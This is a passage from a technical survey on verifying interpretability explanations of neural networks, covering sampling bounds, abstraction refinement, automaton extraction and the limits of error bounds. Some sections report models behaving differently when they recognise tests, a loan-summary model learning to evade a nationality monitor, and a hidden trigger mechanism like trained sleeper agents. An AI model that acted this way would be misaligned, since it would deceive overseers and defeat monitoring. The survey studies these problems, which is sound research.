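Researchers can also combine sampling with proof. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated electric car that follows its lane with a camera. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further processing estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. No one can prove how the estimates depend on lighting or road surface, so Hsieh and colleagues replaced the perception system with a simple model. For each true position of the car, the model allows any estimate inside a certain circle.

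They divided the car's positions and angles into up to 160 cells and built the model cell by cell. Linear regression on the real system's estimates gave the centre of each circle. They used the safety requirement to set the radius, making each circle as large as possible without including any estimate that would make the controller steer the car further off course. A program checker then verified the controller's code together with this model.

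If every real estimate fell inside its circle, the car with the simple model would simulate the real car, and the safety proof would apply to the real car too. Hsieh and colleagues instead estimated the share of real estimates in each cell that fall inside their circles. With 300 images per cell, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most 0.062 below the measured share. In the finest grid, the measured share was above 90% in several cells.

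They warn against reading this share as the probability that the car is safe, because the test images were sampled evenly in a simulator and real driving doesn't produce such an even mix. The chance of at least one estimate falling outside its circle also grows over time. The simulated car makes ten estimates a second, so if each independently had a 95% chance of falling inside its circle, all 30 estimates in three seconds would do so only about 21% of the time. An estimate outside its circle need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies to that drive.

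The share was near zero where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead. In those cells the tracking error was required never to grow, which leaves almost no room for misjudgment when the error is already small. When Hsieh and colleagues kept the same perception system but required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the share was no longer near zero there.

Interpretability researchers could decide what an explanation is for, derive the largest gap between the explanation and the network that is acceptable for that purpose, and then estimate how often the network stays within it. Most instead build an explanation first and then report how well it fits.

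### What the test distribution leaves out

Any bound estimated from samples depends on the test distribution. Hsieh and colleagues found that their shares rose when they tested only on two-lane roads instead of three types of road. The problem is most serious for inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces. The indirect-object dataset has only eight possible gifts, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think the circuit could do very badly on others. A sample can also miss a type of prompt that the distribution includes. If that type makes up one prompt in 100,000, there is a 45% chance that 80,000 tests include none.

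A bound estimated on a test distribution sometimes also applies to a different distribution in use. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the disagreement rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. With k = 100, the bound of 0.000037 becomes 0.0037. But if users enter prompts that the test distribution could never have produced, no finite k satisfies this condition.

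An adversary deliberately chooses inputs that cause failures, so their frequency in the test distribution hardly matters. At a failure rate of 0.00003, a million prompts drawn at random from the test distribution would include about 30 failures, and a directed search could find failures much faster. The adversary can also be a model, as in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's example of editing a reward model (the network that scores another model's behaviour during training) to better reflect human values. The model being trained may then find the inputs on which the edit fails, because those give it a high score.

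The distribution can also affect the explanation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data or in the discovery method's settings produce very different circuits. The formulas in this section treat the explanation as fixed, so a researcher who tunes a circuit on one set of prompts needs new prompts to test it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount, but such a circuit can still fit the network poorly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation generalises.

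Test prompts may also be unrepresentative because recent language models can recognise them as tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it concerns behaviour, not the accuracy of any explanation. But if a network uses a different mechanism when it detects a test, an explanation of that mechanism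 could pass any number of recognisable tests and still be wrong about how the network works in ordinary use.

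## Refining the explanation when a counterexample is found

A proof attempt or a sampled test sometimes turns up an input on which a claim seems to fail. Either the network really does violate the claim on that input, or the explanation is too coarse to show that it doesn't. Verification researchers separate these cases with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000. It starts with an explanation that simulates the system and then repeats four steps:

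1. Check the property on the explanation. If it holds there, it holds for the system, and the loop ends.
2. Otherwise, take a run of the explanation that violates the property and try the same inputs on the system.
3. If the system violates the property too, the counterexample is real. Report it and stop.
4. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Refine the explanation so that this run is no longer possible, and return to step 1.

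### The one-unit network with a longer memory

The explanation "it stores the last symbol" for the one-unit network x′ = 0.25x + 0.75u has a precision of ε = 0.25, which is too coarse to prove that x is below 0.1 after two zeros in a row. After any zero, the explanation is in the state q = 0, which implies only that x is at most 0.25, and a second zero changes neither the state nor the bound. The check therefore fails and might return the input 1, 0, 0 as a counterexample, with a possible final value of 0.25. This counterexample is spurious because the network's actual values on that input are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.047.

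The refined explanation remembers two symbols. If x₀ is the network's value before the last two symbols, u₁ and u₂, its value after them is

x = 0.0625x₀ + 0.1875u₁ + 0.75u₂.

The explanation has no record of x₀, so it uses u₁ in its place and predicts 0.25u₁ + 0.75u₂. The error is 0.0625|x₀ − u₁|, which is at most 0.0625. This gives four states:

| Last two symbols | Predicted value | Possible values of x |
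|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9375 to 1 |

The first row proves the claim for every input that ends in two zeros.

Suppose instead the claim is that x is below 0.2 after a single zero. The loop might first test the input 1, 0, but the network gives 0.1875, so this counterexample is spurious. The two-symbol explanation still allows values up to 0.25 after 1, 0, so the loop has to test another input. On 1, 1, 0 the network reaches 0.234, which is a real counterexample, so the claim is false and no refinement can prove it.

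Remembering k symbols gives a precision of 4^(−k) and takes 2^k states. (Girard's construction with a source of 0.5, described earlier, halves the error.) With five symbols, and so 32 states, the error is below 0.001. The error shrinks unusually fast because the effect of past inputs on this network fades quickly. For a network with the rule x′ = 0.9x + 0.1u, the same construction has an error of up to 0.9^k, so a precision of 0.1 takes 22 symbols and about four million states.

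The loop can prove the claim about two zeros by splitting only q = 0, into "1, then 0" and "0, then 0". The resulting explanation has three states, although x can still be 0.25 away from the predicted value after a 1. Adding detail only where a proof needs it keeps the explanation small, but a different property may need different detail.

Adding memory can also go on forever. If no two 1s in the input are adjacent, x is always below 0.2 after a zero. This is because if x is below 0.2 after one zero, reading 1 and then 0 takes it to 0.1875 + 0.0625x, which is also below 0.2, and reading another zero only shrinks it. But an explanation that remembers k symbols allows any value from 0 to 1 before those symbols, so on an alternating input it always permits a value slightly above 0.2. Lengthening the memory removes one spurious counterexample but leaves another. To complete the proof, we instead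 have to add to the explanation the fact that x is below 0.2 after every zero.

### Merging and splitting neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the loop to ReLU networks. The abstraction is a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input, so any upper bound on the smaller network's output also holds for the original.

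The first step in building the smaller network is to replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divide its outgoing connections among them. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value can only move the network's output in one direction. Copies in the same layer can merge if they share both that sign and that direction. If raising them raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights.

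*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network with two hidden neurons, ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), that outputs three times the first plus four times the second. For x between 20 and 21, its output lies between 680 and 714. Merging the neurons gives 7 × ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so the claim that the output never exceeds 800 fails on the merged network. At x = 20, for instance, the merged network outputs 1,400 but the original outputs only 680, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network.

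With more neurons, the refinement step must choose which to split. Elboher and colleagues run the original and merged networks on the spurious counterexample and look for a neuron whose value and incoming weights differ strongly from those of its merged group. They split that neuron off and check again. The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because enough splits rebuild the original network.

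They tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using the verifier Marabou with and without the loop and a limit of 20 hours per query:

| | Marabou alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety queries solved, of 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Median time on those both solved | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Robustness queries solved, of 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Median time on those both solved | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

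The loop is much faster than verifying the original network directly when a coarse network is enough, but it can be slower when it needs repeated refinement. Starting from the coarsest abstraction, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, almost always worked best. Stopping the merging earlier, once sample inputs began to violate the property, was usually slower. The robustness queries were resolved on networks with an average of 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the original. For the safety queries, the average was 385, which is more than in the original because the preparation step had made so many copies of neurons.

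Cohen and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by also raising the limit on the merged network's output. In their example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so the merged output is always at least 686 higher. The merged output can therefore reach 800 + 686 = 1,486 without the original exceeding 800. It never exceeds 1,470, which proves that the original stays within 800. Across ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, their version finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the earlier method.

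However, the calculation starts from an upper bound of 714 on the original network's output, which already proves that the output stays below 800. Raising the limit never proves a claim that the original network's upper bound would not prove alone. If that bound were above the limit, the raised limit would be lower than anything the merged network can output, and the check would fail. Much of the improvement probably comes from computing bounds on the original network, which a verifier could do without merging anything.

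*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop whose result an independent program could check. The loop would produce one proof that the smaller network has the property and another that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. A safety argument based on an interpretability claim would need the same two parts. The loop is a design that has not yet been tested in experiments.

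### Extracting an automaton

These methods use the smaller system only to prove something about the network. If the claim is that the explanation itself matches the network, a real counterexample is a reason to correct the explanation and continue. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses such a loop for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings.

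Weiss and colleagues use Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* to learn an automaton from a network. L* relies on two kinds of query: whether a given string should be accepted, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* needs a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly. Weiss and colleagues answer the first kind of query by running the network. The second is probably intractable to answer exactly, so they approximate it by dividing the network's activation space into cells, treating the cells as the states of a second automaton, and comparing the two automata.

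A conflict arises when two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* always proposes an automaton without redundant states, so some continuation must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network and the proposed automaton classify either extended string differently, they return that extended string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the network also classifies the two extended strings differently, so the cell is too coarse and they split it.

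Every state of the final automaton is therefore there because of something the network did on an actual input. But the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. In one run the loop stopped at a two-state automaton that fitted its network poorly. The other results ranged from exact to useless:

| Language the network learned | States extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
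| Seven standard test languages | At most 5 | Correct automaton in under 2 seconds each |
| Nine random languages needing 10 states | 10 or 11, once 155 | At least 99.8% average agreement with the network |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 118 | Full agreement on training strings, but unfinished after 400 seconds |
| Simplified JSON lists | 441 | Full agreement on training and test strings, but unfinished after 400 seconds |
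| Simple email addresses | 134 | Nearly random agreement on training strings, unfinished after 400 seconds |

The networks in the last three rows had scored 100% on their training and test sets. For the digits, L* proposed the intended rule after 9.5 seconds. That explanation was easy to follow and agreed with all 22,000 strings in those sets, but the search then found that the network accepted "aca11", which breaks the rule. Further counterexamples followed, and the automaton grew to 118 states. The email network accepted "25.net", and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

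No finite automaton can handle balanced parentheses with unlimited nesting. Each counterexample typically raised the depth that the automaton could handle by one, up to a depth of eight, where it agreed with the network on 99.98% of training strings. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata for the two networks reached depths of only two and three, with 87% and 94% agreement. One of the networks accepted an unbalanced string that the loop found, so "it balances parentheses" would be a wrong description of that network, though shorter than any of these automata.

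### Certifying an error bound with the loop

Automaton extraction has no step that proves the final result. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2022) added one for systems that follow a differential equation. Here the network is the simpler description of a physical model, such as one of a jet engine.

A learner trains a small ReLU network N to approximate the model's dynamics f at a set of sample points. A solver then searches the whole domain for a point x where f(x) and N(x) differ by more than a chosen tolerance e. If it finds one, the learner adds that point and others nearby to its samples and retrains N. If the solver proves that no such point exists, e is a worst-case bound on the one-step error.

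The abstract model then follows N plus an arbitrary disturbance of size at most e. At every moment, the difference between f and N is one of the permitted disturbances, so every run of the real system is also a run of the abstract model. If the abstract model is safe, the real system is therefore safe too. A large e can still prevent a proof of safety, because it enlarges the set of states that the abstract model can reach.

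The result is a hybrid system with one linear rule, or mode, for each on/off pattern of the network's units. Abate and colleagues verified six models this way, using networks with 10 to 28 hidden units and 6 to 32 modes, in times ranging from 19 to 308 seconds. An established tool, Flow*, was faster on two models, taking 1.3 seconds instead of 215 on the jet engine, but failed on the other four. A person could still read six linear rules. The method has worked only on models with few dimensions, because the solver's task gets much harder as variables and units are added.

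More detail generally lets a proof cover more cases, but counterexamples are not always the best guide to where to add it. Peper and colleagues compared counterexample-guided refinement with a grid whose cell boundaries they optimised in advance. Each method tried to prove that states satisfy a property, and the next table shows the share of truly satisfying states for which it succeeded. In the car-on-a-hill example, a neural network controls the car.

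| System | Approximate number of cells | Proved share, refinement | Proved share, optimised grid | Time, refinement | Time, optimised grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 4,900 | 0.916 | 0.872 | 8.6 s | 0.15 s |
| Spiral | 10,000 | 0.939 | 0.932 | 24 s | 0.3 s |
| Vehicle | 125,000 | 0.234 | 0.249 | 1,924 s | 140 s |
| Vehicle | 1,000,000 | 0.452 | 0.786 | 4,262 s | 1,098 s |
| Car on a hill | 4,900 | 0.130 | 0.234 | 97 s | 12 s |
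| Car on a hill | 10,000 | 0.436 | 0.300 | 124 s | 23 s |

For the three-dimensional vehicle, using eight times as many cells roughly halved refinement's average reverse gap, from 2.25 to 1.06. A language model has thousands of activations per token, so splitting its activation space along every dimension is infeasible, and any usable refinement must be limited to a few distinctions that matter.

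### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such distinctions in the results of interchange interventions. They connect two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the predicted answer in both directions, instead of averaging the results into one IIA score. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. They use only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes do not count against the explanation.

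Li and colleagues first tested GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between input tokens. They deliberately began with an explanation whose only variable was the final answer. It had an IIA of about 0.78 at one location in layer 7. The buckets separated inputs where "A and B" is false from those where it is true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is simply C, so on those inputs a location that stores C appears to store the answer. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. The resulting explanation follows the original formula rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

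The second test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements about people filling containers with liquids and asked, for example, who filled the cup. The explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs working in both directions. A classifier based on the model's internal features raised these figures to 98% and 97%, but the position rule is much easier to understand and check.

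The third test examined the explanation that a certain part of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed two buckets, each with an IIA of about 98%, while the remaining cities scored very low. The high scores are weak evidence for the explanation. A swap between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would also pass. A high IIA within a bucket supports an explanation only if some swaps in that bucket should change the answer. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that this part of the activations does not represent language in general.

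The method also needs a candidate explanation to start from. Li and colleagues have tested it mostly on single-variable explanations, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Choosing a repair

Once a counterexample has refuted a claim, there are four ways to respond. They are easiest to compare on the false claim about the one-unit network, that x is below 0.2 after a zero:

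| Repair | Revised claim | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the tolerance | After a zero, x is at most 0.25 | No added complexity, but a weaker statement |
| Split a state | After 0, 0, x is at most 0.0625; after 1, 0, it is between 0.1875 and 0.25 | One more case to remember |
| Restrict the domain | If no two 1s are adjacent, x is below 0.2 after a zero | A condition to check, and no information about other inputs |
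| Discard the explanation | None | No description of the network |

Widening ε makes sense when the looser bound is still tight enough for the claim's purpose. It stops making sense once ε reaches the bound that a trivial explanation achieves. For the one-unit network, "x is always about 0.5" is accurate to within 0.5 using a single state, so a two-state explanation with the same ε would add nothing.

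A split is worthwhile if the new states correspond to something a person can name, as "A and B" did in the logic task. The network's behaviour justifies each of the 441 states for JSON lists, but few readers could use an explanation with that many states. Restricting the domain keeps the explanation short if the boundary can also be described briefly. It works poorly if the only accurate boundary is a classifier over hundreds of internal features, because that classifier would also need explaining.

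Discarding the explanation is the right choice when the failures follow no pattern, or when repairs have made it about as complicated as the network. The refinement loop may never reveal this. In the worst case, a method that merges neurons ends with a copy of the original network, which is correct for a verifier but useless as an explanation. A claimant can limit the number of states and exceptions in advance, and discard the explanation if it exceeds that limit.

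### Repairs that only fit the tests

Repeated repairs can also fit an explanation to its tests. Suppose an explanation disagrees with the network on 5% of prompts, and a researcher finds ten failures in a sample of 200. The researcher adds an exception for each of the ten prompts and retests the same 200 prompts. The explanation now passes on all of them, and the earlier formula 3/n would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the disagreement rate. If the exceptions cover only those ten prompts, the true rate is still about 5%. The formula doesn't apply because the researcher chose the exceptions after seeing the results.

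The same can happen less visibly when the researcher adjusts the abstraction map after a failure, since a flexible enough map can remove almost any counterexample. Restricting the domain has a similar problem, because any explanation holds on the inputs where it passes. The researcher therefore needs to test the boundary on inputs that weren't used to draw it. Li and colleagues do this by training their classifiers on 80% of the data and testing them on the rest.

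A proof over the whole domain avoids the statistical problem. In *Neural Abstractions*, the solver must rule out every remaining counterexample, however many times the learner has retrained on earlier ones. Where only sampling is possible, each revised explanation needs new test prompts and its own share of the confidence error β. Splitting β equally among ten versions raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate, after n tests with no disagreements, from about 3/n to about 5.3/n. Each version therefore needs less than twice as many tests as a single attempt to reach the same limit.

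## What a bound lets one conclude about the network

Once someone has proved that an explanation simulates a network with precision ε, they can answer some questions about the network by examining only the explanation. The most direct questions are whether the network can ever produce an unsafe output and which of several options it will choose.

### Safety limits and decision margins

Take a network that sets the dose of a drug pump. Its explanation has three states, with doses of 2, 4 and 6 units, and any dose of 8 units or more is unsafe. If ε = 1.5, every dose the network gives is within 1.5 units of 2, 4 or 6. No dose exceeds 7.5 units, so the network is safe on every input in the claim's domain. If ε = 2.5, the network might give 8.5 units, and we would need a tighter bound or a more detailed explanation to tell whether it is safe. Girard and Pappas designed approximate simulation for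 this kind of check.

A bound can also show that the network makes the same choice as the explanation. Suppose the explanation of a language model gives the double quotation mark a score of 4.0, the single mark 3.2 and every other token less. If each of the network's scores is within ε = 0.3 of the explanation's, the network gives the double mark at least 3.7 and every other token at most 3.5, so it makes the same choice. With ε = 0.5, the network could give the double mark 3.5 and the single mark 3.7. In general, the top score can fall by ε while a rival rises by ε, so the choice is sure to match if the explanation's lead is more than 2ε.

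The factor of 2 depends on how distance is measured. If ε bounds the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, the two errors can't both reach ε, so a lead of more than about 1.41ε is enough.

This rule also applies to whole texts. If both systems always pick the top token, and the explanation's lead exceeds 2ε at all 50 tokens of an answer, the network writes the same 50 tokens. The rule also limits how often the two systems disagree. If the explanation's lead exceeds 2ε on 97% of prompts, they choose differently on at most 3%. However, agreement on 97% of choices puts no limit on the gap between their scores.

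### Which way the simulation runs

As with exact simulation, the safety argument works only if the explanation simulates the network. Runs of the explanation that match no run of the network can cause only false alarms. An explanation that allowed every possible dose at every step would simulate the network perfectly, but we could not use it to prove that the network's doses are safe.

Showing that the network *can* do something requires the reverse simulation, in which the network simulates the explanation. Suppose a developer wants to show that the pump can deliver at least 4 units in an emergency. The explanation has a state with a dose of 6, but that state may exist only because the explanation is coarse, and the network may never get near that dose. If the network also simulates the explanation with precision 1.5, some run of the network comes within 1.5 of 6, so it can deliver at least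 4.5. Likewise, an evaluator who finds a run of an explanation in which a model reveals a password must still reproduce the leak on the model or prove the reverse simulation to show that the leak is real.

Some claims need simulation in both directions at once. "An operator can stop the pump at any time" is about every state the network can reach and what the network can do from each one. As with the drinks machines, this requires a bisimulation.

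The direction of the simulation usually makes no difference for explanations written as ordinary programs. If both systems accept the same inputs and have exactly one run on each, a simulation in one direction is also a simulation in the other, because being within ε is symmetric. Direction matters when the explanation allows more than one outcome. For example, "The model refuses or gives a partial answer" allows two outcomes on a prompt where the network may only produce one.

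### Properties that the observations leave out

A bound transfers only properties that one can state in terms of the chosen observations, such as a dose of 8 units. No one can yet state "the model is deceptive" in those terms.

People don't agree on what "deception" covers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that the traditional definition is causing someone to believe something false, which critics find too broad because it includes accidents. The paper uses several metrics of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider the narrower idea of strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label, because each label requires a claim about the model's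 beliefs and goals.

In one of their cases, a model summarises loan applications for a second model, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may be planning to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex, and an explanation of either kind could match its summaries with ε = 0. Telling the two apart would require observing whether the model believes that the monitor would object, and there is no agreed way to read this from activations.

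A defender of bounds can answer that the word "deceptive" is what is vague, and that a narrower property would often suffice. "The tone of the summary does not change when only the nationality changes" is observable, and a bound could cover it. Smith and colleagues also recommend testing whether behaviour responds to the beliefs of its target. For example, if a dog whines at the door because it wants to play outside, one can check whether it stops when its owner is plainly sceptical. The equivalent test for the loan model is to change the model's information about the monitor, and a simulation relation can include such changes as labels.

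Using a substitute property helps, but the bound then applies to the substitute. Smith and colleagues consider several substitutes, including detecting statements that a model believes to be false. They judge them valuable but insufficient, partly because it is still as hard to establish what a model believes. They also point out that much of the difficulty affects methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as asking it follow-up questions. Anyone stating a formal claim must at least name the substitute, so critics can object to it.

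### A mechanism that almost never acts

Suppose a network reads 40 bits and outputs a score, and a score above 5 sets off a harmful action. According to the explanation, the score is simply the first bit, x₁. The network also has a hidden unit that counts the number m of input bits that match a secret pattern and computes

h = ReLU(m − 39).

This is 1 if all 40 bits match and 0 otherwise. The network's output is x₁ + 10h, so the explanation is exact on every input but one. With all 40-bit inputs equally likely, the usual measures come out as follows:

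| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Disagreement rate p | 0.0000000000009 |
| Mean gap | 0.000000000009 |
| Chance that a million random tests find the failure | About one in a million |
| Worst-case precision ε | 10 |

Interchange interventions on random inputs would almost certainly miss the unit too, because they insert only values that h took on other sampled inputs, and these would all be 0. Setting h to 1 by hand would expose the mechanism, but researchers tend to avoid values the network did not produce itself.

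A worst-case analysis finds it immediately. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 40 for m, and so 0 to 1 for h, which means the gap can reach 10. Any claim of a smaller ε over all 40-bit inputs is false, so it has no sound proof. A claim restricted to inputs near some harmless examples could still be true, because the secret pattern may lie outside that domain. Such mechanisms have been trained into real models. Smith and colleagues discuss models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger phrase is present.

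The low disagreement rate still gives strong protection against accidents, as long as inputs keep coming from the stated distribution. The explanation never triggers the harmful action, so the network triggers it on at most a fraction p of those inputs. In a billion random uses, the expected number of failures is about 0.001. The low rate does not protect against somebody who knows the pattern.

To guard against such a person, a claimant could give every unexplained part of the network its most harmful value, as Gross and colleagues do with pessimal ablation. In this example, that means setting h to 1, which raises the alarm. But current worst-case bounds for large models are so loose that the alarm would probably sound whether or not there was a hidden mechanism, and a failed proof would therefore not be evidence of one.

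### Several explanations within the same bound

Several different explanations can satisfy the same bound. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three units and computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduce this function without error. On average, the units of each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. They also looked for ways to map each of two candidate formulas for exclusive-or onto the network. Both formulas had mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

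As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

Language models are too large for such a search, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) exhaustively searches small groups of neurons. Each test question links two facts. For example, one leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, Simba in this example. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B,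 Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B).

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. An explanation that named either subset as the mechanism would pass the test. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more sure), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

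Different circuits can also be partial descriptions of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the same tests distinguished them.

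To decide whether two explanations really differ, Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the networks that fit them. Each explanation need only be approximately faithful, meaning that its output stays within a fixed error of the network's. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The distance D between them is the furthest that any network fitting one explanation lies from the nearest network fitting the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva compare the activations of two of them and prove, under several assumptions, that

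(r − s)/(K + 1) ≤ D ≤ r + s + c₁ + c₂ + 2w.

Here r is the error that remains when linear maps convert each network's activations into the other's. The term s combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in relating activations to outputs linearly. K is the most that a difference between circuits can grow when one extracts their activations, and w is the detail lost in that extraction. The terms c₁ and c₂ measure how much networks that fit the same explanation can differ.

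With r = 0.5, s = 0.1, K = 1, w = 0.05 and both c's equal to 0.3, D lies between 0.2 and 1.3, so the explanations must differ, but the exact amount is unknown. A vague explanation fits very different networks, which makes its c large and the upper bound weak.

Sun and Toneva also estimate equivalence with a score that is near 1 when activations cannot distinguish two explanations' networks and near 0 when activations always can. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those and the two that count. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

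This ambiguity does not matter for the safety and margin arguments. If two deterministic explanations each stay within ε of the network, they stay within 2ε of each other, and a valid proof from either holds for the network. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar pragmatic view, that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it. Uniqueness matters when someone relies on an explanation beyond the tested observations and interventions, for example to decide which component to edit.

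Fixing the tests also restores uniqueness if agreement must be exact. Nixon proves that, for a fixed family of tests, exactly one smallest abstraction preserves everything those tests can reveal. If small differences are allowed, the smallest abstraction may not be unique, as in the earlier example, where a neuron with weight 1.0 could merge with either of two neighbours.

### Whether anyone understands the explanation

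A simulation relation does not measure whether a person can use the explanation. A program with ten thousand states can have a smaller ε than one with three, and the definition does not take the number of states into account.

Writing a description in formal logic does not make it readable either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a formal specification guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve specifications that allowed the team to lose, and those who knew formal methods were often overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on people.

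Even an accurate explanation can leave people unable to predict many of a model's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The AI's rule was whether the relevant region contained a peak or a valley. When the highlighting was fully correct, people predicted 69% of the decisions, against 50% for guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the right pattern. When only 55% of the highlighting was in the right place, people predicted 53%. A short written program might do better because it would state the rule, while highlighting only shows where to look.

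Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for measuring readability. In three of them, people use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, find the cause of an error, or suggest a fix. In the fourth, several people write their own explanations to see whether they agree. The prediction task also has a baseline group that works without the explanation. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to doctors or lawyers.

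Some researchers therefore replace the human readers with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. A high score may then reflect what the language model learned in training.

In the prediction task, if the network and the explanation disagree on a share p of inputs, and readers misapply the explanation on a share q, the readers' predictions about the network are wrong on at most a share p + q. With p = 0.01 and readers who err as often as those in Baer and colleagues' best group, the limit is 0.32. Nearly all of that comes from the readers' errors, so halving p would lower the limit by only 0.005.

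Software can check the explanation in a safety proof, but a person still has to decide whether it is checking the right property. People did a similar task in Siu and colleagues' experiment, and they approved specifications that did not guarantee what they wanted.

### What a loose bound is good for

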